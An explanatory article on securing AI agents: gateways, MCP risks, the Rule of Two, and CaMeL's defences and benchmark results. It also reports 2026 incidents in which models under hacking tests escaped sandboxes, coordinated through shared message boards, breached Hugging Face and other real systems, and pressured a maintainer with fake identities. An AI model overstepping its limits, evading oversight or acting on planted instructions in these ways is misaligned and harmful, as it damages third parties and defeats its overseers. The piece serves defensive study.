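The agent should get a token for the task instead of a password, which works until somebody changes it. The hospital's login service could issue a token that expires after 15 minutes and lets the agent do nothing except count letters. Someone who finds the token in a log the next day can't use it. The narrow scope matters at least as much as the short lifetime. The credentials in the Capital One theft were also temporary, but they gave far too much access.

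The database password should stay in a gateway, a program between the agent and the record system. NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* recommends one for each outside resource, so that the model never holds keys it could leak. The agent sends its token and its request to the gateway, which checks both and queries the database. The allowlist then needs one new entry, for the gateway, and the record system still never responds to the agent directly. A database that accepts any command clearly fails NVIDIA's suggested test for designers: "Would I deliberately expose this resource with this interface directly to the internet?"

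NVIDIA also recommends that gateways return vague errors, so that an attacker can't use them to find out which services exist. This makes sense for a public chatbot, but it hinders a coding agent, which relies on error messages to correct its mistakes.

The gateway should also check the rights of the person who gave the agent the task. If an engineer isn't allowed to see the psychiatric ward's letters, the agent shouldn't be able to count them for that engineer. The request has to identify both the agent and the engineer, and the gateway should allow only what both are permitted to do. This check would have prevented the leak of order details from the shop's chatbot. But it doesn't help if planted text leads the agent to misuse rights the engineer has, and on this team an engineer may be able to open every letter.

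The gateway's database account should have read-only access. NVIDIA advises against letting a model's requests make lasting changes unless the service exists for that purpose. The database has to enforce this limit, because an instruction not to delete anything only works if the model follows it.

Limits on the query itself come next. The agent doesn't write database commands. It calls a tool that counts letters, and the gateway puts the agent's two dates into a query that an engineer has written and checked:

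```
SELECT ward, COUNT(*) FROM letters
WHERE discharged >= :start AND discharged < :end
GROUP BY ward
```

This query counts the letters for each ward between two dates. The database treats the dates only as values, so a command entered in place of a date only produces an error. The gateway can also require whole months and withhold any count below ten. Otherwise the agent could learn about one patient by comparing two periods that differ by a single day.

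A cap on volume limits the damage if everything else fails. Suppose another tool has to return whole letters, because some errors are visible only in the text. With no cap, an agent could copy all 14,000 letters in minutes. If the gateway allows 20 an hour, copying them would take 700 hours, or about 29 days, which gives somebody time to notice.

Finally, a person should approve any action that can't be undone. If the agent finds duplicate letters and wants to delete them, the gateway should hold the request and show an engineer the exact records. The agent's summary isn't enough, because misled agents have concealed leaks when summarising their work. These requests have to be rare, or engineers will start approving them without checking.

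The gateway should log the text that led to each request, the parameters, the user's rights and the result, as NVIDIA recommends. The log will contain some patient data, so it needs the same protection as the letters.

Even with these controls, the agent could post the counts on a ticket that an outside supplier can read, because it has permission to use the ticket system and the gateway doesn't control what happens to the counts afterwards. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) makes the general point that "destination authorization is not payload authorization".

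### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect agents to tools that other people have written. An MCP server provides a list of tools with a description of each. The agent's program adds the descriptions to the model's prompt, forwards the model's tool calls to the server, and returns the results to the model. The server carries out each action using its own access rights. A company can write one server for its ticket system and use it with any agent that supports MCP. The hospital's gateway could also be an MCP server.

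The descriptions are a risk because the model reads them. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a malicious server can hide instructions in them and that an agent can't tell such a server from a legitimate one. Chu reviewed 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on agents' tools to misplaced trust in who is giving the instructions. Chu classified the papers alone, so another reader might have grouped some attacks differently.

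Servers that aren't malicious can also have ordinary bugs. In 2025 the security company Snyk described one in aws-mcp-server, which let coding assistants run commands on Amazon's cloud. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian explain that the server built a system command from the text it received without checking it properly, so anyone who added a second command to that text could run that too.

The server typically ran on a developer's machine, where outsiders couldn't contact it. But an attacker could hide instructions in a file in a code repository. If a developer showed that file to the assistant and then asked for a list of storage folders, the model might add the attacker's command to an otherwise normal tool call. Snyk's demonstration used a harmless command that prints the user's name. A real attacker could have run anything the server had permission to run, possibly including commands on the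 company's cloud account.

The flaw was in the server, which should have treated the model's text as untrusted input. No network rule would have stopped the command from running. Teams that install someone else's server therefore have to check its code or run it in a sandbox with few credentials.

### Limiting combinations of access

Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An agent often acquires these one tool at a time. One hospital engineer might connect it to the record gateway, and another might connect it to the ticket system a month later. Each decision is reasonable, but suppliers can write tickets and read the replies, so the ticket system adds both untrusted content and a way to send out patient records. Willison warns that MCP encourages people to mix tools, and that the companies behind the tools can't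 protect users from combinations the users create themselves.

Willison also distrusts products marketed as able to detect planted instructions, and considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and with a 5% chance of success each time, at least one of 14 independent attempts is more likely than not to succeed.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turns the trifecta into a design rule. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

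- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's version, because it includes changes. An agent that deletes records on a stranger's instructions does harm even if no data leaves. If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does. The hospital team could divide its agent's work like this:

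| Task | Properties kept | How the team removes the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out how a new library works | A and C | The sandbox holds only invented letters |
| Fixing the script that reads real letters | B and C | The agent reads only checked documentation and the team's own tickets |
| Comparing a supplier's ticket with the record system | A and B | The agent can't post or change anything, so an engineer reads its answer and replies |

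Meta allows an agent to change its combination during a session if the change cannot be reversed. The agent could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens the record system.

Applying the rule takes judgement about what counts as untrustworthy. A hospital doctor's discharge letter, for example, may include paragraphs pasted from an outside referral. Text can also move from one session to another. If the agent copies an example from a public web page into a script on Monday, it will read the same text on Tuesday as part of the team's own code. Meta suggests filtering material by who wrote it, but that would work here only if the repository recorded that the example came from outside. Chu describes a slower version, in which a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later.

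Meta says the rule isn't sufficient by itself. It doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and a user may approve a warning without reading it.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, is designed to make it safe for an agent to have all three properties. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how it works. One language model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a second reads untrusted text and has no tools.

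Suppose an engineer asks the hospital's agent to read the newest ticket about missing letters, count the letters for the month it mentions, and post the count on the ticket. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. The planning model reads the engineer's request, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python with four steps: fetch the ticket, extract the month, count the letters, post the count.
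2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. For the second step, the interpreter gives the ticket's text to the reading model, which returns only a month.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies, which are small functions that inspect the labels and allow or refuse the call.

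If a supplier hides an instruction to export all the letters in the ticket, only the reading model receives it, and the program has no export step. At worst, the reading model returns the wrong month.

Separating the models isn't enough for every task, however. If the engineer had asked the agent to email the count to the contact named in the ticket, an attacker could have substituted a different address without changing the plan. The policies exist for such cases. One could block the agent from sending hospital figures to anyone who isn't on a list of permitted readers.

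### How well CaMeL works

The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the material the agent reads. Singh and Srinivasa report that the original CaMeL paper gave a success rate of 77% on these tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, which is a small reduction given the strong guarantee CaMeL provides.

Later tests found greater drawbacks to CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on all 97 tasks and 629 attacked versions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which also presents an alternative, ran the 16 banking tasks three times each, with CaMeL's policies on and off. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems of several CaMeL agents, all without policies.

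| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, policies on | None | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, policies off | 138 of 141 with one model, counting only attacks that the normal plan could carry out | About twice as many |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, no policies | 0.2% on average, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without CaMeL, on a separate set of industrial tasks |

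The 30% may be too low, because the developers of a rival system have little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. But a low attack rate means little unless the agent also finishes its work, since an agent that does very little is hard to attack. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs on the MiniMax-M2.7 model and found that much of the protection came from runs in which the user's task failed along with the attack. The model usually wrote a program that fetched the information and then stopped.

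Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planning model commits to a program before it reads any data. If the hospital's ticket says the details are in an attached log, an ordinary agent opens the log. CaMeL's program has no step for that unless the planning model included one in advance. Stronger models plan for more of these cases. The two strongest in the test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 percentage points on the industrial tasks.

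Without policies, attacks almost never succeeded in one test and almost always succeeded in the other, probably because the attacks differed. In the 141 runs that Garby and colleagues counted, the plan already included every action the attacker needed, such as a payment, so the attacker only had to supply a false account number. CaMeL's separation of the two models does not prevent such attacks, so only the policies can stop them.

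The policies also block legitimate tasks. A user may want the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, but a policy that treats all file contents as untrusted will block the payment. Garby and colleagues' own system lets the planned program mark a value as trusted in an explicit, reviewable step. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file. Tracking where data came from can't prevent this, because the user asked the agent to trust that source.

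CaMeL may also add less protection to the newest models, at least against known attacks. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. They caution that these results don't show the newer models are immune, because attackers had some success against every leading model in a large public competition where they could adapt their attacks.

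### What CaMeL doesn't cover

CaMeL's labels can miss information that leaks through a program's decisions. Garby and colleagues describe a program that handles a secret bank balance. In a simplified version, the program sets a public value to "rich", then changes it to "not rich" if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program doesn't change the value, so CaMeL leaves it labelled as public. If the program then sends an email only when the value is still "rich", the email reveals that the balance is high.

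That leaks only one fact, but CaMeL also retries programs that fail. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on the secret, so an attacker who can trigger many retries could learn an entire number one bit at a time.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the design trusts the user's first prompt completely. If the engineer pastes a supplier's email into the request, the planning model treats the email as the engineer's own words. An attacker can also manipulate the answer the user sees, and acting on that answer can do harm.

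The protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents to summarise job applicants from a database and send the summary to a colleague. An instruction they planted in the database had no effect on the agent that read the database or on the coordinating agent that received the data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

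Passing data between agents separately from instructions fixed this and stopped every attack in the paper's tests. On the industrial tasks, the fix lowered performance by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

Policies also apply to one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as that every open ticket must eventually be closed. It may also run a long program almost to the end before a policy blocks the last step. Their extension checks the program before it starts and has the planning model repair any program that breaks a rule.

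The hospital could use CaMeL for a fixed routine, such as counting letters each month and posting the result. It is much less suited to debugging, because each step depends on the last error message, which the planning model is not allowed to read. The team would do better to rely on the gateway and the Rule of Two for its coding agent.

### Official advice in 2026

On 1 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Security Agency took part. In its announcement, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) lists three new risks from agents: gaining more privileges than intended, behaving in unforeseen ways, and making it unclear who is accountable.

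According to the news summary *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. This is stricter than OWASP's advice to use least privilege and human approval, which doesn't rule out sensitive work.

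Under the agencies' advice, the hospital's agent could keep the tool that counts letters by month, since the counts describe no individual patient. The hospital would have to remove the tool that returns whole letters, even with a limit of 20 an hour. An engineer would then have to read the problem letters and describe the error to the agent, or invent a letter that causes the same crash.

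## July to December 2026: models under test reach real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, each disclosed that models under test had attacked real systems. All three had been measuring how well models can hack. In such a test, an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The testers had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking to see what the models could do without them.

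The agents attacked real systems while looking for a way to complete their task, and no outside attacker had misled them. OpenAI's agents got through a boundary that was in place, Anthropic's testing partner had left a connection open by mistake, and AISI had left one open on purpose. The hospital's coding agent has a much less dangerous job, but it depends on the same kinds of boundary.

### OpenAI: a package service with internet access

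OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes without a direct internet connection. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use its own installation of Artifactory, a JFrog package service that could download packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it send internet requests for them, a form of server-side request forgery.

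The trouble began in May, during training, when agents were given tasks they couldn't complete. One task depended on files on Google Drive, which the sandbox blocked, and another needed a protein database file that was missing. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload the missing file. It could do this because OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same login, which let them write to Artifactory as well as read from it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May agents were also reaching the internet.

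OpenAI's technical report describes two missed chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not learn how significant these findings were. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test that was using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test could continue.

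On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new sandboxes, blocked the flaws it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another flaw and were back on the internet. They had also set up a new message board that needed no login.

Many of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents searched for answers online and concluded that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. Between 10 and 13 July, they used login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, along with flaws in the company's systems, to run code on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets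 and to download four private code repositories.

Most of these agents already had the correct flag. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found the flag, so they kept looking for a better answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI linked the two investigations on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day. The company reports no effect on its customers' data.

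### Anthropic: a connection left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environments.

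In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public Python package registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third test, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic initially contacted two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the attack.

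In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found more runs with internet access that the first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found no other case as serious. All four incidents came from Irregular's environments, and the newly found one dated from January 2026, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about six months.

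Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the same kind of mistake gave OpenAI models internet access in a test at Irregular. The models broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack.

### AISI: access granted on purpose

AISI gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

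| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports nine runs out of 43. AISI notes that most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, not separate incidents. That agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

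The activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but nobody had been watching the test while it ran.

Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and thought the attacks were to be expected given the open internet access and disabled safeguards. This is a fair criticism of the set-up, but 112 runs with the same open connection had no unauthorised actions, so the connection made the attacks possible but doesn't fully explain them. AISI says the risk had been acceptable with earlier models and that it was too slow to reconsider that risk as models improved.

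One agent also left public messages on GitHub that invited other agents to work together, and later agents used the accounts and files it left behind. The notes in Artifactory had the same effect. Separate sandboxes don't isolate agents from each other if agents in one can write something that agents in another can read.

### Which restriction would have changed the outcome

| Restriction | OpenAI | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | AISI |
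|---|---|---|---|
| No shared service with internet access | Would have closed the way out | No effect, because the machines had a direct connection | No effect, because AISI had granted a direct connection |
| Testing the connection before each run | Would probably have found nothing wrong | Would have revealed the mistake | No effect, because AISI knew about the connection |
| Keeping the tester's credentials away from agents | Would have hindered the first message board but not the second | Little effect, because the agents found or created their own | Little effect, because the agent created its own accounts |
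| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Would probably have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion | Would probably have stopped the attacks | Would probably have stopped the attacks earlier |

OpenAI's direct block on outbound traffic worked. On 9 July an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but the network controls blocked the connection. It got out only by going through Artifactory. This supports putting the block in the network, but such a block doesn't stop an agent from going through a service on the other side that can itself connect to the internet.

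At Irregular, a simple script that tried to open a public website from inside the sandbox, and cancelled the run if it succeeded, would have detected the problem in January. The same script would have found nothing wrong at OpenAI, because ordinary connections failed there as intended. To find a flaw like OpenAI's in advance, someone has to attack the sandbox seriously, and a capable model is well suited to doing that.

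Keeping credentials outside the sandbox matters less here than it did for the hospital's record system, because these agents mostly used other people's logins or ones they had created themselves. The Hugging Face users could have helped by not publishing their logins. Working passwords on public pages are a risk even if no model memorises them, because an agent with internet access can search for them.

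Live monitoring is the only measure in the table that would probably have helped in all three cases. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes while it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had such monitors in July but didn't run them on these tests. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI was testing its own monitors on an incident it had already studied. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and the staff who responded on 27 June let the test continue.

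Anthropic's results are similarly mixed. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But some of its other new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had written so often that its surroundings were simulated that these monitors treated them as simulated too. A monitor that also checks network traffic would have had better evidence, since a connection to the real PyPI looks the same whatever the model writes about it.

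### What the testers changed

OpenAI now designs its controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service can't by itself open the internet or other internal networks. OpenAI's technical report explains how it is putting this into practice:

- High-risk code may not have direct or transitive internet access. Transitive access means getting out through something else that is connected, as the agents did through Artifactory. Where a task needs web pages, the code may only use a service that stores copies of them.
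- Two separate layers enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.
- Technical controls are meant to prevent a program or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.
- High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine, and OpenAI is developing automated tests in which its own models attack these defences.

OpenAI also removed Artifactory from this research environment entirely.

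The hospital's design has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because its filtering proxy is also a shared service with internet access. If the agent exploited a flaw in the proxy, the allowlist would no longer protect anything. A firewall on the far side of the proxy could limit where the proxy may connect. This is easiest if the team keeps local copies of its libraries and documentation, because the proxy's only necessary internet destination is then the outside company's API. The server holding those copies should have no internet connection, and the agent should be able to read from it but not write to it. An engineer can download new versions on another machine, check them and copy them over.

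Anthropic had already set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April. This didn't prevent the incidents, because they happened on another company's machines. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore sets out rules for everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, including Anthropic itself. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and the API keys must stay outside it. Testers must confirm this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. During the test, a live monitor that has been given the permitted scope must end any run that goes beyond it. Anthropic allows exceptions when a test needs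 the internet, but first wants to work out whether it can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

Another rule is that testers should write "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no access but does, it may treat everything it finds online as part of the exercise. An instruction not to access the internet is still useful if somebody has left a connection open.

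AISI has stopped giving its hacking tests open internet access by default. Anyone who wants that access must justify it, and AISI is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring.

Anthropic and AISI now also check that a task can be solved in the permitted way, partly for security. OpenAI's agents started to probe Artifactory after the sandbox blocked files they needed, and in some of AISI's runs a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed. But AISI notes that agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. A strict allowlist can accidentally make a task impossible, so the hospital's agent should have an easy way to report that it needs a blocked site and then stop.

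### What the changes cost

In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was tightening its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI also moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and only some research had resumed.

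Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August. Its earlier security effort had taken about 150 product engineers off their normal work, and most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer.

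Neither company has published what this cost, and the companies also used the pauses to work on the models' behaviour, so the pauses don't show the cost of network isolation alone. Isolated tests may also underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who have internet access. AISI allowed internet access for that reason. The hospital would give up much less by isolating its agent, which needs only a few dozen libraries and has no reason to behave like an attacker.

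### The boundary and the model's behaviour

One view is that a well-behaved model wouldn't have attacked Hugging Face even with an open connection. On this view, the testers' main mistake was to run models without the instructions and checks that customers normally get, and better isolation doesn't fix the underlying problem.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production system prompt (its standing instructions) and harness (the program around the model). OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer on records of the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

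That is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, and it is worth using in every test. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so we can't tell from the figure how much the instructions contributed. The number of attacks that remain also depends on the original rate. If agents compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs without these measures and 0.2% with them, OpenAI should still expect about two compromises from running each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks once. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to help many others because they shared what they found.

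The incidents are limited evidence of how well instructions work, because Anthropic's prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope and AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone. Clear instructions might have prevented some of the attacks. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

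Other evidence shows that understanding the limits doesn't reliably stop a model from crossing them. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, because its task concerned only the practice target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, but the intrusion went ahead without them.

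Mythos 5 was harder to deter than Opus 4.7. When Anthropic edited the record of its PyPI attack to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but it now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in simulated versions of AISI's test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reported similar results in other companies' models, though less prominently.

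Anthropic's new tests include a hacking exercise that models can solve only by going outside the stated scope. In Anthropic's replication, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they may behave better on real systems. However, Mythos 5 had also said its environment was simulated when it attacked real systems.

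In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Isolation limits the damage when a model behaves badly, and good behaviour means the isolation is tested less often. If a team can do only one properly, isolation is the better choice, because the team can check it before a run and it applies equally to every agent. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. AISI (2026) likewise holds that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

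The hospital's agent is far less likely to act like this, because nobody is instructing it to break into anything. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside tests. The team should still state in the prompt that the patient record system is off limits, and make sure the network blocks any connection to it.

### The European Commission's response

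The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, the office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

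On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. If it finds a breach of the Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

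The Act exempts research, so it may not cover these incidents. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers had already disputed that reading in October. If the lawyers are right, the Commission can't use the Act to penalise the kind of testing in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached other organisations' systems.
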